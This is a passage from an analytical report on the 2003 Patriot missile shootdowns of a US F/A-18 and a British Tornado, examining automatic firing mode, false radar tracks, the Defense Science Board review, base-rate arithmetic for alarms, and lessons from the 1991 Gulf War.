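According to Central Command's summary, a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Central, the battalion's command post, which marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected what it took to be a missile, heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Because the reports reinforced one another, the people at both batteries and the command post became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile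 missile".

Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery. His sources said that its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position for the missile, and that the symbol indicated several batteries were tracking it. The track looked unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. The command post's display also showed a second object, which the system labelled unknown.

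The tactical director at the command post gave the order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the missiles launched without any further decision. Echo's crew could have called up a display of the track's speed and other details, but the missiles left before anyone could read it. White radioed that he could see two launches. His father told UPI that White died six seconds later. Echo's screen showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

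The three accounts agree on the outline and differ in what they add.

| Step | Central Command's summary | Hawley | Riggs's Army sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A missile appears | Two batteries mistake White's aircraft for one | A false track, later put down to electromagnetic interference | A credible missile symbol, aimed at Echo |
| Headquarters responds | Accepts the track and grows more confident | Not described | Confirms the track |
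| The order | Sends the battery to launch status, in breach of procedure | Tells batteries to make launchers ready, meaning only to prepare | Tells Echo to bring its launchers up |
| The launch | Two missiles; press reports give no firing mode | Automatic, from the first available launcher | Automatic, before the crew can check the data |
| The hit | Two missiles bring down the jet | The interceptor's seeker finds the F/A-18 instead of a missile | The screen reports a missile destroyed |

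Two press reports of the summary differ on the order, the most important part of the sequence. The Washington Post wrote that the command post "ordered that two missiles be launched". *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC report, quotes the summary as stating that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". If the quotation is accurate, the official finding was that headquarters ordered a change of status and a launch followed, which fits both Hawley's and Riggs's accounts. The Post's reporter could easily have read this as an order to fire, since it had that effect.

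Hawley is the only source for what the director intended, and he leaves open whether the director never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Riggs's sources deserve some caution. They told him that the other battery's radar had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, but both governments' investigations established otherwise or blamed the failed IFF. The sources were probably better informed about their own battalion.

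### How a safeguard became a trigger

In theory, the standby order gave automatic mode the main safety feature of semi-automatic mode, because no missile could launch until a person acted.

But the person's action meant something different in the two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, an operator authorises an engagement against a particular track, and everyone involved understands this as a decision to shoot. Under the standby order, the equivalent action applied to the launchers, not to a particular track, and soldiers also had ordinary reasons to take it, such as preparing in case they needed to fire.

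The timing made this worse, because a tactical director was most likely to want launchers ready when a threatening track had just appeared, which was when the order would fire them. The second look that commanders wanted therefore had to happen before the order. The director seems to have expected it to come afterwards, between readying the launchers and deciding to fire, but in automatic mode there was no interval between the two.

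Patriot offered ways to make the launchers ready without risking an automatic launch at the track. The battery could have switched to semi-automatic mode before raising its launchers. An officer could also have first put the track on hold, using an "engage hold" command that UPI, drawing on Army documents, says prevents automatic launches against a chosen target. Either step would have taken a few seconds, and the director would have had to remember the firing mode of batteries some distance away. The published accounts do not establish whether the status panel at the command post displayed the firing mode, or whether the director looked at it.

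Central Command found that soldiers had violated the "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" but did not publish those procedures. They might have required a change of mode or permission from higher up. Either would have helped prevent the accident, so without that detail it is hard to judge whether the safeguard was badly designed or people skipped part of it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knowingly decided to fire, though the computer had misclassified the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that this decision followed existing procedures and rules. If Hawley is right, nobody with the authority to approve the 2 April engagement knowingly did so. More scepticism at Echo's consoles would have helped only if someone had acted on it before raising the launchers.

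The battery that hit the Tornado had too little outside contact, whereas Echo had a working command post and a report from another battery, and both reinforced its mistake. The reports came from the same type of radar running the same kind of software, so whatever misled one battery could easily mislead another. A report from a radar aircraft, or from whoever was controlling White's flight, would have been much stronger evidence because it would have come from outside the Patriot system.

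### A second aircraft, and a battery that waited

White's companion in the other F/A-18 nearly died the same way. Riggs's sources said that the object labelled "unknown" suddenly appeared as another ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the track's data, and the aircraft returned safely to the carrier.

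The next day, by the same account, Echo's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post, which gave it authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These episodes are the best evidence from the campaign that Patriot crews could overrule the computer, but both accounts come from unnamed soldiers who spoke to one reporter. Alpha's situation was also easier than Echo's. Alpha was farther back and had more time, and the missile on its screen was not, as far as anyone reported, about to land on it. Echo's restraint came a day after it had fired on what seemed to be the most credible track it had ever seen. Even so, Alpha's officers apparently found something in the data that made them hesitate, so a crew with time to look could sometimes find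 evidence in the system's data that its label was wrong.

### What the radar had detected

Central Command's summary treats White's aircraft as the object that the batteries mistook for a missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and that the F/A-18 happened to be near where the interceptor searched for its target. The first account describes a classification error about a real object, as with the Tornado, while the second describes a track that did not correspond to any object.

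Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT who had challenged the Army's claims for Patriot in the 1991 war, proposed a mechanism that could connect them. A radar sends out a pulse and works out an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol considers what happens when two similar radars operate close together in the same mode. A pulse from the second radar can bounce off an aircraft and reach the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. The first radar then treats the late pulse as an echo from something farther away. The extra distance is

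(*c* × Δ*t* + Δ*R*) / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is the difference in the timing of the two pulses, and Δ*R* is the difference in the distances they travel. If the second pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late, light has covered another 30 kilometres in that time, and the false object appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

When the radar is pointed upwards, a false object farther along the same line of sight appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of an Iraqi short-range missile. In his worked example, an aircraft flying at Mach 0.85, about the speed of an airliner, was enough to produce this match. On this theory, White's aircraft, or one near it, could have caused a false ballistic missile to appear some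 distance away.

The mechanism would explain why the trouble appeared in 2003. John Pike, who directed the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. The mechanism is also one form of the electromagnetic interference that Hawley mentions. But Postol called it a guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries stood. The delay between the pulses would have to stay steady or change smoothly for many seconds, because a false object that jumped around would be unlikely to form a convincing track.

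Two facts about 2 April fit more easily with a misclassified aircraft than with a false echo. First, Echo and the first battery believed that they were watching the same missile. Two radars in different places would be expected to see an aircraft at the same point, but each would place a false echo along its own line of sight. Second, both interceptors appear to have struck White's jet, according to UPI and MIT Technology Review. That is easier to explain if the jet was the target all along than if two seekers searching for a nonexistent missile both homed in on it.

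Postol argued that this was not bad luck, because an interceptor should search only a limited area. He said that missiles which turned sharply to reach friendly aircraft had a second fault, in how they locked on to targets. Coyle blamed the software more generally, telling the Arms Control Association in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that it was unclear whether Patriot's programmers had properly used the radar's information to tell an aircraft from a missile. No published official finding establishes whether Patriot misclassified the aircraft or followed a false track. Some observations support misclassification, but they are too few to rule out the other explanation.

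The answer affects what a supervisor could have done. If the system put a missile label on a real F/A-18, the track data display that Echo's crew had no time to open would have shown an object flying far too slowly for a ballistic missile, and a few more seconds might have saved White. If the radar instead produced a false object with the speed and descent of a missile, the same display would have appeared to confirm the threat, and the crew would have needed information from outside Patriot. Alpha's hesitation suggests that the data on the other F/A-18 did look wrong, but the two tracks may not have had the same cause.

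### The reprimand

Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal written censure, for the tactical director. The board held that there was enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the missiles had launched, and it faulted the director for not doing so.

Patriot's "hold fire" command destroys an interceptor in flight, but the director had very little time to use it. UPI reported that White died six seconds after his radio call, and NBC reported that he died less than ten seconds after seeing the launches. The missiles may have been in the air a little longer. In that time the director would have had to notice an unexpected launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and have the command carried out. If the track had been real, destroying the interceptors would have left Echo exposed to a missile that might have carried a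 chemical warhead.

Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome nobody knew at the time. He adds that in both shootdowns the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that their commanders shared an exaggerated belief in the system's reliability. Hawley had warned about automatic mode since 1992 and had a professional stake in that interpretation. But his argument is persuasive for the seconds after launch, because the published record describes no evidence that reached the director in that time and pointed to a friendly aircraft.

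The order to raise the launchers is harder to excuse. Anyone directing Patriot batteries needed to know what that order would do in automatic mode, and Central Command found a breach of procedure at this point. But much of the responsibility belongs to whoever devised the standby arrangement, which required an officer to remember a distant battery's mode during what looked like an attack. The reprimand, as Hawley describes it, was for neither the order nor the standby arrangement.

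It is also uncertain whether the director ever received it. When Central Command released its summary, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that there were no plans to punish anyone and that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The two accounts could both be true, because the Army board only made a recommendation, which a senior officer could have rejected. Dennis White did not want the soldiers punished and said he did not hold them responsible.

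### What has not been published

Central Command released its summary on 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. The summary gave no reason for the misidentification. The spokeswoman said General John Abizaid, who led the command, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know the outcome. In June 2005 Central Command and the Army still declined to comment beyond their official reports, and Pike described the unclassified material as "pretty vague".

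The published accounts omit three technical details that would settle most of the disagreements: the recorded track, the criteria by which the computer classified it, and the area in which the interceptors were set to search. A fuller document may have circulated, since Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* relayed a reader's remark that White's father kept a copy of the accident report on his website. Declassification might still leave the cause of the track uncertain because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night. They had a long history of breaking down, and spare parts were scarce.

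## The Defense Science Board review and the arithmetic of rare errors

The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign, whereas each accident investigation traced the causes of a single aircraft loss. The Board could therefore compare the two shootdowns with the missiles Patriot intercepted and the thousands of friendly flights it did not fire on.

### The task force and its evidence

Michael Wynne, the acting under secretary of defense for acquisition, ordered the review in June 2003, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. The board set up a task force under Michael Williams, a retired Marine Corps general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The other eight members were consultants or worked for defence companies and laboratories. According to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the task force's charter covered logistics, doctrine, training and personnel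 as well as equipment, and required members to understand the causes of every fratricide incident.

The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but the board posted a summary online in March 2005. The summary is dated January 2005 and contains about three pages of findings.

The summary also lists about forty briefings, given at seven meetings. Michael Eison, from the Army office that manages air and missile defence programmes, gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting and was the task force's government adviser. The task force's early picture of Patriot's performance therefore came largely from the organisation responsible for Patriot. It later heard from the Army's inspector general, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators, Central Command, Raytheon and Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works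 for the Navy. It spent one whole meeting on IFF. The list has no entry for the crews that fired or for the British inquiry.

The task force wrote that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its findings are best read as descriptions of conditions that made mistakes likely. For example, they do not establish whether the computer misclassified White's F/A-18 or followed a false track, although the summary describes the aircraft as having been classified as a ballistic missile.

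### The verdict on missile defence

The task force judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted an interception as successful only if enough other sensors had observed it, which is why the ninth is merely "probable". No ballistic missile fired at the coalition caused damage or deaths.

The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The task force accepted that this made them easier targets. But their short range left little time to intercept them, and the coalition wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

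The figure of nine covers only missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to an Army history described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not fully explain the other nine, though it implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reported that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank, argued that Patriot should have intercepted all nine of those. Her claim goes further than the evidence, since a battery has no reason to fire at a missile that will land in empty desert. But her objection does show that "nine out of nine" counts only the missiles Patriot engaged.

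Other official totals differ. Fox News noted that Central Command had earlier claimed at least 10 interceptions out of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait, and nobody explained why the later count was one lower.

### Three shortfalls

The task force wrote that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. It was "puzzled" that nobody had found support for a lasting fix. According to Arms Control Wonk, Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon testing, said the reason was that the Pentagon had never considered IFF as important a purchase as large, visible weapons.

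The summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4, but even a low one would have mattered. If friendly aircraft had failed to answer on one sortie (one flight by one aircraft) in a hundred, that would have meant about 410 failures over some 41,000 coalition sorties. The nine ballistic missiles did not answer either, so about 98 per cent of the objects that did not answer would have been friendly. The task force wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and to add protection that did not depend on it, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

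The next shortfall was in shared situational awareness, a common picture of what was in the air. The task force thought the military was "a long way from" having Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchange their tracks, although people tended to assume they already did. A data link alone would not be enough. Two radars will usually place the same aircraft at slightly different points, so their tracks must also be matched before data from one radar can correct another's label.

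The U.S. Army air defence school's paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) supports this finding with specific failures. Patriot units did not receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two of the networks meant to carry it. Planners had not emphasised connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait, and units had worked out how to fit in with neighbouring battalions "on the fly".

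Finally, the task force criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as a poor match for this war. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

The Army school's paper helps explain how that mismatch could persist. It found that soldiers generally knew very little about the data tables used to initialise Patriot, where the values came from, or how they affected the air battle. A crew can hardly adapt a system to a particular war without knowing which settings reflect assumptions about the enemy.

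### More control for the operators

The task force recommended "more operator involvement and control", supported by changes to software, displays and training. It expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against aircraft and missiles at the same time. It also thought the Army could build these lessons into MEADS, the planned successor, whose three radars per battery would cover every direction. But the move to MEADS would last until about 2015, so existing batteries needed attention in the meantime.

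Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes two unclassified passages from the full report. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) One recommends moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy that gives operators awareness and control of the engagement process. The other recommends training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The two recommendations belong together because requiring an operator's approval adds little protection if the operator has only practised approving correct alarms.

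Some analysts disagreed that the remedy should focus on the operator. Ding (2024) traces such accidents to software and procurement decisions that made users likely to fail. Lewis, who had briefed the task force, later argued in a paper for CNA (2018) that human control of the final decision to fire is an inadequate safeguard.

Time also limits what extra control can achieve. According to the Army history, roughly 90 seconds were available to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7, a short-range rocket. In the Tornado case, Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the decision, while the RAF inquiry gives one minute. Hawley and the inquiry may have measured from different moments, but a half-minute check would fit only within the longer time.

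### Millions of chances for a rare mistake

The task force argued that the size of the campaign alone made some accident likely. It counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and wrote that the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". Pairing every flight with every battery gives

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000.

If a battery wrongly engaged a friendly aircraft in one pairing out of a million, about 2.5 such mistakes would be expected during a month of war. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 91 per cent, so even a system this accurate could be expected to kill friendly airmen.

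The one-in-a-million error rate is only an example, and the two aircraft actually lost don't confirm it just because two is close to 2.5. The 2.46 million figure is the most pairings there could have been between those flights and those batteries, and the real number was much smaller. Patriot units were spread over eight countries and about 1.4 million square miles, according to the U.S. Army's *NETCOM remembers the 286th SC and NC 51's combat contributions in OIF*, so a flight from Kuwait to Baghdad never came near a battery in Jordan. Each radar also watched only a sector of the sky.

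The flights also differed in risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary compiled as the fighting ended, gives the exact total as 41,404 sorties in 720 hours, including about 9,000 by tankers and nearly 7,700 for airlift. A tanker cruising at a steady altitude is much less likely to resemble an incoming missile than a fast jet descending towards a battery.

This correction makes Patriot look worse. If only a tenth of the pairings occurred, there were 246,000 chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced about one shootdown in every four such wars. Two shootdowns would suggest a rate nearer one in 123,000.

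On the other hand, the Air Force's total leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters. A battery could also see the same aircraft going out and coming back, and its computer reevaluated each track many times, so one pairing of aircraft and battery could contain many opportunities for error. The errors were also not independent, since an aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't reply to any battery it passes.

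A false track is a different kind of error from misidentifying a real aircraft. If interference created the missile that Echo Battery saw on 2 April, the chance of such an error depended more on how many radars were transmitting nearby, and for how long, than on the number of sorties. Riggs's sources spoke of hundreds of these false tracks. Suppose there were 200. Even if the same battalion had also seen all nine real missiles, only about one in 23 missile symbols on its screens would have been genuine.

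The task force described the overall traffic as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", which is loosely rounded down. Dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,560, and the Air Force's exact total gives 4,600. If the comparison includes all 23 Iraqi missiles that the Army's history lists, the ratio falls to about 1,800 to 1. These are overall figures, and the ratio over any particular battery depended on local traffic and threats. But friendly flights outnumbered missiles so heavily that the choice of ratio makes little difference to the argument.

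### What an alarm means in different wars

An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know how likely it is to represent a real missile. That probability depends on both the accuracy of the classification rule and the base rate, meaning the relative numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft to be classified. Bayes' rule combines the two to calculate it.

Let *M* be the number of missiles, *N* the number of friendly sorties, *s* the share of missiles that the rule catches and *f* the share of friendly sorties that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are real is

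(*s* × *M*) / (*s* × *M* + *f* × *N*).

Patriot's real error rates are not public, so this example uses invented ones. Most people would call a rule excellent if it caught 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flagged only one friendly sortie in 10,000. Over the war's 41,000 friendly sorties, that rule would produce about 4.1 false alarms, however many missiles the enemy fired.

| Missiles in the war | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
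| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 9 | 8.91 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 23 | 22.77 | 4.1 | 85% |
| 900 | 891 | 4.1 | over 99% |

In odds form, the same calculation starts from odds of about 1 to 4,560 that a given object is one of the nine missiles. A missile is 9,900 times as likely as a friendly sortie to set off this rule (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so an alarm multiplies those odds by 9,900. That is very strong evidence, but missiles are so rare that the resulting odds are only about 2.2 to 1 in favour of a missile, or 68 per cent.

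An operator who approved every alarm would be wrong less than once in 200 times in a war with 900 missiles, but almost one time in three in a war with nine, even if the symbol, software and training were identical. With 900 missiles, pausing over each alarm could also let missiles through. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the review confirmed Patriot had performed as designed. This could be true and still be little comfort, because the designers had prepared for a war with many more missiles.

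Such wars do happen, as in the recent fighting involving Iran. The Army command that ran Patriot in 2003 engaged 125 ballistic missiles in twelve days and later helped neutralise over 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, according to an officer's account in TWZ's *Army downed more than 1400 Iranian missiles and drones in Epic Fury*. A crew that learned general suspicion from Iraq could react too slowly in such a war. It needs a current estimate of how many real threats and friendly aircraft to expect. Coyle made a similar suggestion when he told SpaceNews that commanders should give Patriot operators information about the aircraft likely to fly over them.

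The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much operator oversight helps. Suppose a person checks each alarm against a flight schedule and so clears nine out of ten friendly aircraft, without dismissing any missiles. False alarms fall from 4.1 to 0.41, and in the nine-missile war the share of alarms that are real missiles rises from 68 to 96 per cent. If the person only repeats an IFF query to an aircraft whose transponder is dead, false alarms do not fall. The benefit of the greater operator control the task force called for therefore depends heavily on fixing the other problem it found, that a battery could be cut off from outside information.

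### Anti-radiation missiles in a war without any

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a different label from the one it gave the F/A-18, so the relevant number is how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq fired. The evidence suggests it fired none, as The Times had reported. The Air Force's summary lists 1,224 incidents of anti-aircraft fire, 1,660 launches of surface-to-air missiles and rockets, and 19 surface-to-surface missile launches, but no anti-radiation missiles. That omission proves little on its own, but forces usually launch these weapons from aircraft. Elliott's *Roche, Jumper give Senate war update* reports that on 26 March, three days after the Tornado's loss, the Secretary of the Air Force told senators that the Iraqi air force had not flown a single sortie against the coalition.

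With no hostile anti-radiation missiles to detect, every alarm would have been false under any classification rule, though a better rule would have produced fewer alarms. Coalition aircraft did fire 408 HARMs, an American type of anti-radiation missile, and an American F-16 damaged a Patriot radar with an anti-radiation missile. Patriot could therefore have correctly classified a missile as anti-radiation but wrongly identified it as hostile.

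Nobody could be sure of this beforehand. Iraq had about 325 combat aircraft at the start of the war, although the Air Force rated their overall capability as low. A planner might reasonably have allowed for one anti-radiation missile during the whole campaign. Under the illustrative rule, about 19 per cent of alarms would then have been real. With the same illustrative losses and risks as for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, waiting is better than firing when the chance that an alarm is real is below 70 per cent, so the crew should hold fire.

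Operators could not be expected to do this calculation during an alarm, but someone at headquarters could have done it before the war.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Hawley measures the same campaign differently. American Patriot units made eleven engagements, destroying nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. The same two mistakes amount to about one per 20,700 sorties, or 0.005 per cent.

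Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. The first is the risk per sortie, which matters to a pilot about to fly and was tiny for most pilots. A supervisor deciding whether to trust an engagement needs to know how often engagements are wrong, and 18 per cent is the closer guide to that, though it leaves out alarms on which crews held fire. If Alpha Battery had fired at White's companion, as its orders allowed, three of twelve engagements would have been wrong, or 25 per cent.

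Eleven engagements are too few to measure the rate precisely. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The corresponding interval for the risk per sortie would run from about one in 171,000 to one in 5,700. The 18 per cent average also combines two kinds of engagement and describes neither well. One of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles was a mistake, as was the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile.

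There were too few events to determine whether one firing mode was safer than another, or how much a particular repair reduced the risk. They do show that a failure is possible under real conditions, which matters when people have assumed otherwise, and investigators can trace how the safeguards failed without a large sample. The number of friendly flights is better established than any error rate, and its size supports the task force's criticism of automatic trust even without a precise estimate of how often Patriot was wrong.

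Measuring a rare error takes far more trials than a war or a firing range usually provides. To be 95 per cent confident that a rule wrongly flagged no more than one friendly sortie in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 friendly sorties with no false alarms. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote of the 2004 and 2005 tests that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

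## What tests, exercises and earlier combat had shown before 2003

In January 1991, early in the Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired more than 20 missiles at targets that did not exist. The Army thus had evidence twelve years before the 2003 invasion that the system could report false threats. Few of the soldiers who ran Patriot in 2003 seem to have known this. Commanders and crews in Kuwait told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false missiles on their screens. The Army already knew about much of what surprised them, and part of the explanation lies in how Patriot came to have an automatic mode.

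### A mode designed for nuclear war

Hawley once asked a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the company got the logic that controls engagements in automatic mode. The engineer replied that it came from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system to enter service, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators had permission to start, the computer ran the battle with very little input from them.

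Hawley thinks that was reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies there, so an object arriving on a ballistic path during such a war is very probably a warhead, and the designers had little reason to ask whether it was friendly. Patriot works much lower, where returning bombers, transports and helicopters share the sky with the enemy, so mistakes in classification or identification are far more likely.

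The only source for the Safeguard story is a conversation that Hawley recounted in 2017 without citing a document. The story is plausible, but his criticism does not depend on it, because automatic mode suits a sky with few friendly objects regardless of who designed the mode.

From the late 1970s until the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, Hawley worked on a series of development studies. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred operating mode. The studies indicated that it should not be, at least against aircraft, because the engagement logic was "brittle", meaning that it handled the cases its designers had foreseen but became unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. In its first guidance on tactical use, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in Patriot anyway, because the logic was available and a Cold War situation might require it.

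That guidance predated Patriot's ability to engage ballistic missiles. Later upgrades added that ability, which gave automatic mode a purpose it had lacked in 1984, but they did not make the mode safer for friendly aircraft.

### Launches at nothing in 1991

Patriot's new role was first tested in combat when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The system had never defended against a Scud before, according to *Patriot Missile Defense*, a 1992 report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

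Shortly after the air campaign began in January 1991, an alarm reached the crew of Battery A of the 2nd Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, which was guarding the airport at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The crew put on gas masks and chemical suits, and the battery fired two missiles without any warning from satellites. The Army credited it with the first interception of a ballistic missile in combat, but there had been no missile to intercept. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* quotes an Army history that dates the launch to 17 January, while the Pentagon's later account dates it to the 18th. Iraq did not fire a ballistic missile at the Dhahran area until 20 January. Two decades later, an advocacy group was still celebrating the launch as Patriot's first success.

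The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 false targets between 18 and 23 January. Batteries fired at only some of them, using 22 missiles according to one report and 24 according to an official. If batteries usually fired missiles in pairs, as Battery A did, they engaged false targets eleven or twelve times in those six days.

Stray radio signals caused Patriot's false targets. The signals came from radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars, test equipment and communications systems, and some entered Patriot's radar through its back, which the designers had left open. Software flaws then let the computer process the noise as a target. The Army changed the software and covered the backs of the radars with makeshift shrouds.

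In the first days, the computers directed the batteries' responses, and soldiers had no role in the decision to fire. Units later switched to a manual mode, in which operators chose when to launch. The Department of Defense found no engagements of false targets after 23 January and presumed that the repairs had ended them. It gives no date for the change of mode, so manual control may also have helped, but nobody can now separate the effects of the two changes.

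If Hawley is right that interference created the track in the F/A-18 case, the events of 2 April 2003 followed much the same course as these launches, including the soldiers' belief that they had destroyed a missile. In 1991, however, no friendly aircraft was in the way. The type of interceptor may also have mattered, because the PAC-3, unlike the missiles of 1991, could search for a target on its own.

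Evidence that Patriot nearly shot down friendly aircraft in 1991 is much weaker. Hawley mentions "anecdotal reports" of close calls in automatic mode, which he attributes to classification and identification errors, but he gives no number, date or unit. The Department of Defense quotes the chronicle of an Army hospital unit that took shelter on 17 January and later heard that radar had confused returning B-52 bombers with Scuds. The unit learned this secondhand and did not say whose radar it was. The department thought most of the war's 60 or so other false alarms came from satellites detecting bursts of heat on the ground, such as those from exploding bombs.

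### How the guidance was reversed

In the worst Patriot failure of 1991, a battery failed to engage a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran on 25 February and killed 28 Americans. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a software fault made its tracking calculation less accurate the longer it ran, until the system searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. Israeli data had shown two weeks earlier that accuracy fell after only eight hours of continuous running. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

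The war gave commanders reason to favour firing quickly, because a missile that was not intercepted had killed 28 soldiers, while two dozen shots at nonexistent targets had killed nobody.

During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's employees that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review, and the Army cut its own estimate of the success rate from 96 per cent to about 56. These rates were calculated per Scud and excluded launches at false targets, so even the sceptics' figure did not measure how often Patriot fired at something it had misidentified, the kind of mistake that would matter in 2003.

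Hawley says the Army came out of the 1991 war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that complacency led it to rely on the automatic mode its own guidance had once ruled out. He adds that it then reduced its crews' experience and training. The change of policy was less simple than he suggests because, according to the Pentagon, units had moved away from automatic firing during the war itself. Hawley and colleagues wrote that Patriot fought ballistic missiles fully automatically in both wars with Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's account. Perhaps practice differed between units, or some returned to automatic mode once their radars had shrouds. Either way, experience in 1991 had given the Army reasons both for and against using automatic mode.

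### Operational tests and joint exercises

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how 20 years of human-factors work on the system had missed the problems. Hawley reviewed the assessments and test reports and published his answer in 2007.

Before 2003, a series of operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon under conditions meant to resemble war, had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley does not give the dates of these tests, how many there were, or how often the errors occurred. Developers looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, but software upgrades did not fully correct the errors. Crew training and operating procedures did not include information about them, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

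Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the system's known weakness in classification, but nobody tested whether they could. Testers could have shown trained crews a mixture of real missiles and friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as missiles, then counted how many of the aircraft each crew spared and how many of the missiles it let through. Without such results, the Army was relying on crews to correct the computer's errors but did not know how often they would succeed.

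Human-factors specialists had spent much of their effort checking controls, displays and symbols against a military design standard and giving questionnaires to panels of experienced users. Hawley objects to relying on questionnaires because operators new to a function "don't know what they don't know". He found no discussion of supervisory control in the documents, and no mention of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 or of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although specialists elsewhere had written about both events at length.

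Poorly prepared soldiers made test results harder to interpret. In 1990 Hawley and a colleague, E. W. Frederickson, reviewed a sample of Army operational tests and found this to be one of the most common reasons why tests left the questions they were designed for unanswered. If a badly trained crew fires at a friendly aircraft in a trial, the cause could be the software, the crew or both. On Patriot, the usual response was to call such an event an isolated training issue and leave it for later, and in most cases nobody returned to it.

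Army procedure encouraged this. A programme manager had to produce a repair plan for faulty equipment before the Army would release it, but no such rule covered faults in training or doctrine. The same bias towards equipment fixes was visible in 1991, when the open-backed radars got shrouds and new software within days or weeks, but no one was clearly responsible for deciding when to trust automatic mode.

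The Defense Science Board reported Mode 4 failures in pre-war exercises, so the services were already familiar with friendly aircraft failing to reply. The board's public summary does not name the exercises or cover how often Patriot crews had practised dealing with such aircraft.

### Hawley's warning of 1992

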